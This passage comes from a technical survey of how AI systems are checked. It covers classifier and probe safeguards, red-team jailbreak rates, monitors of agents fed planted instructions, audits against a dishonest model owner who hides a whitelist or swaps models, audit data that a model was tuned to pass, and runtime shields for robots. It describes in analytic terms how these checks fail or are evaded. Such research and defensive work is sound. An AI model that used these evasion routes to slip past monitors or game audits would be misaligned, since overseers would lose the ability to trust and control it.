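*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. It is built around an activation probe, a small classifier that adds very little computation because it reads activations the guarded model has already computed. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

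The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first one detects sensitive topics. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology, and a second one that needs more compute runs only if it is.

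Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Their figures for computation are relative to the older design with separate classifiers, not to the guarded model.

| System | Added computation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
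| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the last system's cost at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. Most of the saving follows from simple arithmetic. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost per query is

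$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and sends it about 10% of exchanges, so the average compute per exchange is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times $c_2$. A probe uses almost no compute and sent on 5.5% of exchanges, so its average is 0.055 times $c_2$, about an eighth as much. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

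The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of queries, so the fall from that design is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes any harmful requests that the system rightly flagged, so it is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly refused.

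The vulnerability figures come from people whom Anthropic invited to break the systems. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and if attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be the most robust, but one successful attack is weak evidence for the ranking.

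This rate is also quite different from the share of harmful requests that a system catches, because most attempts fail and an attacker can reuse one that works. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers to measure something closer to a catch rate. When they used only the probe, set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

### How much the catch rate depends on the test

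In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report errors separately for different kinds of request. They tested probes meant to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because many legitimate security questions look similar. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to recognise the same requests, with the probe they selected for further experiments.

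| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests reworded to avoid detection | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

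The probe caught 91% of short harmful requests but only 58% of the reworded ones, so a detector's catch rate means little without a description of the test. The results also depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. A developer who worried more about attacks would choose a lower threshold, which would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

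The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the other queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of queries to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

The delay a check adds depends on when it can run as well as how much computation it uses. A probe can score a prompt as soon as the model has processed it, and Anthropic's classifiers process the answer in batches while the model is still generating it. A check that needs the complete answer, such as a program that tests a proof, makes the user wait until both the model and the check have finished.

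### A thousand false alarms for each real failure

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and a detector catches 95% of the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other queries. In a day with 100 million queries, the model fails 100 times. The detector flags 95 of those failures and about 100,000 harmless queries, so about one flag in 1,050 is a real failure.

In general, if $p$ is the failure rate, $d$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

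$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

For very rare failures, the share of flags that are right is close to $dp/f$. Catching every failure would therefore barely raise that share, from one flag in 1,050 to one in 1,000. To make half the flags right, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million. To show that she had done so, she would need to run about three million harmless test queries without a false alarm.

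If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, the day's flags take more than 3,300 hours to review, or over 400 people working eight-hour days. Each reviewer reads 240 flags a day and sees a real failure about once every four days, so they could easily fall into the habit of dismissing every flag. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless flags, they produce 1,000 false confirmations a day, compared with at most 95 correct ones.

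The detector is still useful, because reading 100,000 queries is far easier than reading 100 million. Whether its flags are good enough depends on what the operator does with them. Refusing one harmless request in 1,000 may be reasonable if it stops the model from helping with a weapon, but closing a customer's account after a single flag would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

The share of correct flags also changes with the failure rate, even if the detector stays the same. If Eve sold so many triggers that one query in 1,000 contained a trigger, and the detector still caught 95% of those queries, about half its flags would be correct.

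### Adding a second check

A second, more expensive check can filter the flagged queries before anyone reads them. Suppose it also catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would then flag about 90 of the 95 failures and 100 of the 100,000 harmless queries it receives. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, and one person could review them all in a day.

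In practice, the two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the harmless queries that the first check wrongly flags tend to be those that most resemble failures. In Google's tests, both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised far more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary prompts. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless queries it receives, 10,000 false alarms remain and only about one flag in 110 is correct. Combining different kinds of check may help. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and a separate classifier's than between the scores of two separate classifiers.

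The second check examines only what the first one flags, so it can't catch a failure that the first one misses. Operators therefore have a reason to make the first check flag generously, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computation but doesn't cause a refusal. If the first check catches 99% of failures and flags 5% of harmless queries, the second has to examine about five million queries a day instead of 100 million. If the second check catches 95% of the failures that reach it, it finds 94 of the 100 failures. Anthropic's system works this way, and it refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

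### Repeated checks and drifting thresholds

A language model that works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task, gives the operator many occasions to check it. If each check has a false-alarm rate of $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate, 40% of harmless tasks will set off an alarm over ten checks, and 64% over twenty. Even at 0.1% per check, about one harmless task in ten would set off an alarm over 100 checks. Fewer tasks are affected if the false alarms tend to fall on the same ones. With ten checks at 5%, the share can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

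Gao also tested probes on an agent that reads web pages, emails and other material containing planted instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm, so the test was stricter than scoring single runs. One probe gave unsafe attempts a higher score than safe ones about 92% of the time. But with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, slightly fewer than the 40 Gao had planned to include. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%. The complete failure was not typical, since the best-supported monitors on two other benchmarks caught 64% and 72% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting.

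Choosing a threshold also requires data. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives about 3,000 tasks for a rate of 0.1%. The operator can't use these harmless tasks to estimate how many failures the detector will catch.

The threshold may also stop working when the developer updates the model, because the update changes the activations that the probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied them unchanged to newer versions of the same models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a developer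 who tested only the ranking would have missed the problem.

The repair takes little work. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. But somebody has to do this after every update, so checking each query also requires work for each version.

### Letting the owner do most of the audit

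An outside auditor who tests every new version may be able to shift most of the work to the model's owner, even if she doesn't trust him. Couteau and colleagues designed interactive proofs of proximity that do this for averages. The tolerance $g$ is the gap between the largest error the auditor should accept in the owner's claim and the smallest error she should reject.

Suppose Eve claims that her tax model is wrong about 10% of filings, and the IRS wants to reject the claim if it is off by more than one percentage point, so $g = 0.01$. Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The IRS would therefore need on the order of $1/g^2 = 10{,}000$ evaluations to test the claim alone, each requiring an expert to work out the right verdict. With Eve's help, a simple version goes as follows:

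1. After Eve has fixed the model, the IRS draws 10,000 random filings and sends them to her.
2. Eve evaluates the model on all of them and reports, for each filing, whether the model was right.
3. The IRS confirms that the reported error rate is close to 10%, then evaluates about 100 of the filings itself, chosen at random.

If the model is wrong about 11% of the sample, Eve must misreport at least 100 of the 10,000 filings to report an average of 10%. She doesn't know which ones the IRS will evaluate, so each spot-check has at least a 1% chance of exposing a false report. One hundred spot-checks have a 63% chance of exposing her, and 300 have a 95% chance. Estimating the average takes a number of evaluations proportional to $1/g^2$, but catching a lie about it takes only a number proportional to $1/g$. The figures of 100 and 10,000 leave out constant factors, which depend on how certain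 the IRS wants to be.

In another version, Eve states the total number of errors instead of sending 10,000 separate reports. She then states the totals for the two halves of the sample, before learning which half the IRS will follow. They keep halving until they reach one filing, after about 14 steps, and the IRS evaluates it. If Eve's total is 100 too low, the missing errors have to be somewhere in the halves. However she distributes them, a random path ends at a false report at least 1% of the time, and the IRS can repeat the process along other paths.

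The procedure shifts most of the cost to Eve without reducing the total. If an expert charges \$50 per filing, for example, Eve pays \$500,000 and the IRS \$5,000. Couteau and colleagues consider this reasonable because the owner benefits from a good result. The IRS still has to collect all 10,000 real filings. If it accepts artificial filings from a public generator, it needs to generate only about 100 itself. If a lottery draw held after Eve has fixed the model selects the sample, any number of auditors can reuse her evaluations. But the certificate then applies to artificial filings, which may represent small groups of taxpayers badly.

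The two sides must also judge answers in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues' protocols allow some disagreement, but the tolerance must be more than twice the average disagreement. At a tolerance of 0.01, Eve's experts and the IRS's must disagree on fewer than one filing in 200. That is hard to achieve when judging tax fraud, and probably harder when judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

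Like any estimate of an average, the certificate misses failures rarer than the tolerance. Eve's whitelist covers one filer in 100,000, so it can change the error rate by at most a thousandth of the one-point tolerance. The IRS could ask for a tolerance of one in a million, but it would then need on the order of a million evaluations of its own. Without Eve's help, it would need only about three million random tests with no failures, so her help saves little when failures are this rare.

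## Whether a certificate still describes the system that answers

Suppose the IRS audits Eve's tax model in January and certifies it. By April, the model is running on particular hardware, alongside other software, with that year's filings as input. A change to any of these, or to the model's weights, can make the January verdict false even if the auditors made no mistake.

### How a verdict goes out of date

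The provider may serve a different model from the one that was tested. Most customers reach commercial models over the internet and see only the answers, so a provider can save money by using a smaller model or a compressed copy. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A vendor could fine-tune a model for safety, publish the good test results and then serve the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that the answers from 11 endpoints followed a different distribution. Compression or different settings may explain some of these cases, and the comparison didn't measure safety,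 but test results for Meta's weights didn't strictly apply to what those customers received.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes a model's weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than \$0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Common, harmless training sets also weakened its safety training, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old, and today's models may lose more or less of their safety training. The weights can also change only slightly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with the chat version, which Meta had trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Their weights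 differed by only about 5% on average.

A system can also gain new abilities while its weights stay the same. A model that only chats can write something harmful, but if the developer lets it browse the web and send emails, it also reads pages written by strangers, and its mistakes can be actions as well as text. The planted instructions in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments endanger only a model that reads web pages, so testing the chat version alone would not reveal the problem.

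Finally, the inputs can change. If a new tax credit changes what people write on their returns, Eve's 90% accuracy may fall even though the model is the same. A proof about a stated set of returns remains true, but it may cover fewer of the returns people file.

### The same weights on another machine

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adding 4 gives 4. Real computers keep more digits, but a large neural network may add up thousands of numbers for a single neuron. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software and how many queries the system handles at once. It can also vary from run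 to run on parallel hardware.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a theoretically sound verifier isn't necessarily practically sound. In their terms, a verifier is theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if whatever it proves is true of every output the deployed network can produce.

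Careful verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the exact value always lies between them. In the calculator example, a verifier that subtracts first makes no rounding errors, so its lower and upper bounds are both 4. That is correct for exact arithmetic, but a deployed system that adds first returns 0, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues show that such cases exist in every standard floating-point format if the system may add numbers in any order. If the system always uses one known order, the verifier's bounds hold when it uses the same order. Otherwise, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

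Szász and colleagues tested eight existing verifiers on four networks for recognising handwritten digits, which they had designed to behave differently in different environments. On a graphics processor with the same software, one network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers caught the fault in that network, but each missed the fault in at least two of the others. One of these failed almost completely at a different numerical precision. In the other, the bad behaviour was possible but did not appear in any environment the researchers tried.

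These networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the results don't show that ordinary networks change this much between machines. If the supplier is honest, the IRS would mainly have to worry about filings close to the border between two verdicts, where a tiny difference can change the verdict. A proof about the exact mathematical model is not enough if the supplier is Eve.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one to require strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rule. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding errors, as a possible alternative. A certificate that relies on a fixed environment would apply only in that environment, so moving the model to a new type of processor could require a new proof.

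### Proving which model took the test

If the IRS only rents access to Eve's model, it can't look at the weights to see whether she has changed them. South and colleagues describe a way for Eve to prove that she hasn't without revealing them. She publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with different weights. She also supplies zkSNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that someone did a calculation correctly. They can keep some of its inputs secret, in this case the weights. The procedure is as follows:

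1. Eve fixes the weights $W$ and publishes their hash $H(W)$.
2. She runs the model on a test set. For each test input, she publishes the answer and a proof that weights with the hash $H(W)$ produce it.
3. The IRS checks the proofs and calculates the score. If Eve wants to keep the individual answers secret, she can publish the score alone with a further proof that it is correct.
4. When the model is in use, the IRS can challenge any answer. Eve then has to prove that weights with the same hash produce that answer.

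The proved test score is a model-level check, and each challenge is a per-query check on whether that score still applies.

Checking a proof takes little time, but producing one can take far longer than running the model. South and colleagues report these figures for one proof:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the prover's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.7 MB |
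| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 2.4 minutes | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

Proving time depends mainly on the number of operations, so the language model takes longer than the larger image generator. The language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates. Proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours on one machine, though several machines could work on different tokens at once.

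South and colleagues therefore suggest that Eve "predict, then prove". She delivers the answer immediately and proves it later, or only if somebody challenges it. This slightly weakens the guarantee, because a late proof shows that the certified weights can produce the answer, not that Eve used them at the time. The proof system also uses rounded numbers, so the two sides must agree on how far the proved answer may differ from the one Eve delivered.

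Random challenges work well against wholesale substitution. If Eve replaces the model with a cheaper one that gives different verdicts on 10% of filings, 29 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing her. But if she switches models only for the 1,000 people on her whitelist, random challenges will almost never catch her. The IRS would have to demand a proof for every filing, or at least for every filing that the model passes.

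### Spot-checking the calculation

Proofs for larger language models exist, but they are slow. Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM, a system that specialises in such proofs, on Llama-2-7B and needed 388 seconds to prove one inference. Their own method checks a random part of the calculation instead of proving all of it. A neuron's value depends only on its weights and the values of the neurons that feed into it, so anyone who has these numbers can check one neuron without running the rest of the network. The client starts with a commitment to the correct weights, a short code that prevents anyone from changing them later, and the check proceeds as follows:

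1. The server runs the model, records the value of every neuron, and sends the client the answer with a commitment to the whole record.
2. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer, then a random neuron among those that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The server reveals the recorded values and weights needed to check the neurons on this path.
4. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

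Checking neurons anywhere in the network would work less well than checking a complete path. The values from two models tend to differ mainly in the later layers, so a check on an early neuron could easily pass. A complete path always includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the client knows and the server can't fake.

Committing to the record takes 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times less than the zkLLM proof, and revealing each entry adds very little time. The client checks the path in 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB against zkLLM's 183 kB, and it reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

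The method also provides a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers cases where a server runs a different model whose outputs differ substantially. In their experiments, the method distinguished the base version of Llama-2-7B from the chat version on all 25 texts. Their several attempts to forge a record that matched the certified weights all failed, but this doesn't rule out better forgeries.

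A server that alters the calculation in some other way may escape detection. If it tampers with one neuron in a layer of $N$, a random path has a $1/N$ chance of including that neuron. Many layers in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 neurons, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 12,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. They recommend the method where many queries give repeated chances to catch a dishonest provider, or where the penalty is large enough that even a small chance of detection deters cheating.

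These methods establish which model produced an answer, but none shows that the answer is safe. If Eve's certified weights already contain the whitelist, she can pass every challenge, because the certified model itself approves the fraudulent returns. South and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with test scores. A developer can tune a model to the benchmark, serve exactly that model and pass every check, even though the model is bad at everything else.

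### When the provider has seen the audit data

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how far an audit score can differ from real performance. They examined cryptographic schemes that certify a model's accuracy, fairness or differential privacy (a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model). An accuracy certificate, for example, proves that the committed model's error rate on the audit data is at most some threshold $t$. The auditor wants to know the error rate on new data from the same source, and can infer it only if the audit data is independent of the model. The data is not independent if the provider sees it before committing to the model.

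Luck and colleagues produced models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Other models had almost no gap between men and women in the audit but a gap of nearly 100 percentage points on fresh data. Requiring a proof that the provider trained the model correctly doesn't prevent this, because the provider chooses the training data. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data also failed to expose the problem.

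Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes are at least partly vulnerable, often because their designers suggest auditing on public data or don't specify when the provider sees the audit data. FairProof, which certifies individual decisions while the model is in use, is among the three that resist this kind of manipulation. The cryptography in the vulnerable schemes works as intended, but it proves a weaker statement than the auditor needs.

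The repair is to change the order of events. The provider first commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample, and the provider proves how the committed model performs on it. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts the model if its error rate on $n$ examples is at most $t + \delta$. The probability of rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most $t$ is no more than

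$$2e^{-2n\delta^2},$$

and the same limit applies to accepting one whose true error rate exceeds $t + 2\delta$. With 10,000 filings and $\delta = 0.02$, this is below 0.1%. If the IRS sets $t$ at 10%, passing the audit then shows that Eve's error rate is at most 14%. To lower that figure to 12%, the IRS needs 40,000 filings.

Proving the results makes such an audit take much longer. At South and colleagues' speeds, one machine would need about nine hours to produce 10,000 proofs for the small image classifier. For the small language model, it would need almost 11 months, even if every answer were a single token. The IRS also can't reuse the sample for Eve's next version, because she has now seen it.

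The repair doesn't extend easily to differential privacy, which depends on training data that only the provider controls. It also doesn't help find the whitelist, because a fresh sample of 10,000 filings is as unlikely to expose it as any other random test of that size.

### Reusing a proof after an update

An honest developer who fine-tunes a verified network has to verify it again. Incremental verification tries to save some of that work by starting with the case splits the old proof needed, so the verifier can avoid searching for them again. It still recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the new proof is as reliable as one made from scratch. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues report average speed-ups of 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the aircraft collision avoidance networks.

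Proof sharing reuses part of an earlier calculation. The verifier finds a range of values for each neuron in layer $k$ and proves that every combination of values within those ranges leads to an acceptable output. It stores these ranges as a template. For a new set of inputs, it calculates bounds on neuron values only as far as layer $k$. If the bounds at that layer fit inside the template, every output is acceptable and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. For example, if the template allows a neuron any value from 2 to 5, bounds of 3 and 4 fit, but bounds of 3 and 6 don't.

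A template depends only on the layers after $k$, so it remains valid if an update changes only earlier layers, although the verifier has to recalculate the bounds leading up to it. If the update changes later layers, as most fine-tuning does, the verifier must prove the template again before reusing it.

Suppose a network has $L$ layers that each take the same time to analyse, and a share $\rho$ of the new input sets fit a template at layer $k$. Ignoring the cost of making and checking templates, proof sharing then saves a fraction

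$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}$$

of the work. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and 80% of input sets fitting, it saves about 46%. A template at an earlier layer would save more on each match, but fewer input sets usually fit there.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains why some networks gain nothing from proof sharing. A template has to contain the bounds for every input set it covers, so if one set leaves a ReLU undecided between on and off, the template does too. When different input sets leave different neurons undecided, a template that covers them all leaves too many undecided, and its bounds become too loose to prove the property.

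Das and colleagues tested networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, using 750,000 verification problems for each. An earlier policy, which always placed one template at each of two fixed layers, ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times the speed of ordinary verification, so it was sometimes slower. Their tool, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 problems per image, then picks the most useful layers, or uses no templates if they are unlikely to help. It ran at 0.96 to 2.10 times the speed of ordinary verification and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier policy.

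These experiments share proofs between many problems on one unchanged network, so they don't measure how much time this would save after an update. Earlier studies did reuse templates on compressed copies of a network, which suggests that templates can still work after small changes. But even at twice the speed, exact verification would not be feasible for large language models.

### What EU law requires when a system changes

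The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires checks before and after sale for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as models that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and for most of the uses the Act lists, it can do this without an outside auditor. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose using zero-knowledge proofs to give regulators evidence of compliance without exposing trade secrets or personal data. They consider this practical mainly where the proof doesn't have to be ready immediately.

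A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, such as regular retraining within stated limits, don't count. A bank that buys a credit model and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. While the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance and report serious incidents, and the bank must monitor how it operates.

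These duties do not yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

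The definition of a substantial modification fits some changes better than others. Replacing the credit model with a cheaper one would normally require a new assessment if it affected compliance. Moving the same weights to a new processor would require one only if it affected compliance, which the provider might not discover without testing. If the loan applicants change while the model stays the same, nobody has modified the system, so the duty to reassess doesn't arise. The bank and the provider then have to rely on monitoring to notice that the original results are out of date.

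## Dividing the inputs between proof and runtime checks

A proof that covers only some inputs can still reduce the work of checking a deployed system, as long as the operator can tell which queries it covers. Suppose a verifier proves that the taxpayer's name does not affect the output of Eve's model when the reported income is below \$50,000, but runs out of time on higher incomes. The IRS could then resubmit only the higher-income returns under a different name to check whether the output changes.

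Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this kind of division for cars, drones and robots that rely on large models. They consider full verification of a general-purpose model far from technically feasible, and for many open-ended tasks nobody can state what to verify. They would instead prove properties of the smaller parts and monitor the system while it runs. If the conditions for safe operation no longer hold, the monitor restricts the large model's actions or hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller doesn't have to complete the task, and might only brake a car or keep a drone hovering.

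### Skipping the check where a proof holds

A shield is a program that replaces a robot's unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Shielding every step can be slow, and the replacement action may be a poor choice for the task. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use verification-guided shielding, which relies on a pre-deployment analysis to find where the shield is unnecessary.

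Their robots have two networks. The controller, which is far too big to verify, reads camera images and, in most of the tasks, instructions in plain English. It passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module, which has only two layers of 32 neurons. The safety module also reads simple sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, and chooses the action. Under one rule, the indoor robot must not drive forward if the three central distances are all 20 cm or less.

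If $s$ stands for the sensor readings and $z$ for the controller's numbers, each rule has the form

$$s \in R \implies \text{action}(s, z) \notin U \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where $R$ is a range of readings and $U$ is the set of actions that are unsafe there. Because the rule must hold for every $z$, it doesn't matter whether the controller has misread the image or misunderstood the instruction. The method then has three steps:

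1. Before deployment, a verifier divides the safety module's possible inputs into a certified region, where the module follows the rules, and an uncertified region, where the verifier could not establish this.
2. While the robot is running, it carries out the module's action without a check if the current input is in the certified region.
3. If the input is in the uncertified region, the shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

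Corsi and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings: a point moving around a flat arena, a wheeled robot indoors and a four-legged robot outdoors. The indoor robot had either a custom controller or one built from SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The verifier took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes per system, and no run with the shield broke a rule.

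| Task | Sensor readings | Inputs certified | Actions overridden | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat arena | 2 | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 3 | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

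With the shield, SmolVLA's success rate fell by 12 points, although Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. The shield changed only about one action in 90. The SmolVLA system also had a larger certified region than the other indoor system, so the certified share is a poor guide to how much the shield will interfere. Interference depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it tries to do there. Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on the loss, but it is too loose to be useful here. For a run of 500 steps with 8.8% of inputs uncertified, the limit is at least 44 times the largest possible reward for the run.

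"Certified" also means less here than in an exact proof. The verifier guarantees, with 99.99% confidence, that the module breaks a rule on at most 0.5% of the certified region by volume. But a robot doesn't encounter all inputs equally often. If it spent all its time in a thousandth of the input space, every input it met could belong to that 0.5%, with the shield off. Eve could hide a failure there too. The absence of violations is therefore mainly a test result, and even 300 runs without one would only show that the violation rate is below about 1% per run.

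It's also unclear how much computation the method saves. With a few rules and three or four possible actions, the shield needs only a handful of comparisons to check an action, and finding the input's region may take just as long. The saving could be larger for a robot with continuous controls, where searching for a safe replacement action can be slow.

Corsi and colleagues also moved a version trained in simulation, with 77.1% of its inputs certified, to a real indoor robot. Over 18 runs, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time with or without the shield. It never collided when the shield was on, but collided in 27.8% of runs when the shield was off. The localisation equipment sometimes gave the controller the wrong position, but the shield still worked because it used a separate distance sensor.

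The shield also needs a safe action to switch to. The indoor robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward. If all the readings on its left and right are 20 cm or less, the rules forbid all three actions. Adding a "stop" action would solve this for a slow wheeled robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

### Proving only what can happen in the next few seconds

A verifier that works before deployment has to consider every possible state, although the system will visit very few of them. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead verify at runtime the states that the system could reach soon. In their example, a grid with 100 points per dimension needs $100^6$, or a trillion, points to cover every state described by six numbers, while a single path through the same space needs about 100.

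In their method, the object to verify is a barrier function, which is a certificate that a system stays safe. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state $x$ and must meet three conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state in which the system can start;
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state;
- wherever $B(x) = 0$, the system's motion does not lower $B$.

A system that starts with $B \ge 0$ can then never reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross the border at $B = 0$. Engineers often train a neural network to serve as $B$, so the network may fail to meet the conditions. At each step, the monitor proceeds as follows:

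1. It works out a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its controls.
2. If that region contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next reading.
3. Otherwise, it finds the border $B = 0$ between the current state and an unsafe one, and checks the third condition along the part of the border that lies inside the region. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, so each piece requires only a small set of linear inequalities.
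4. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

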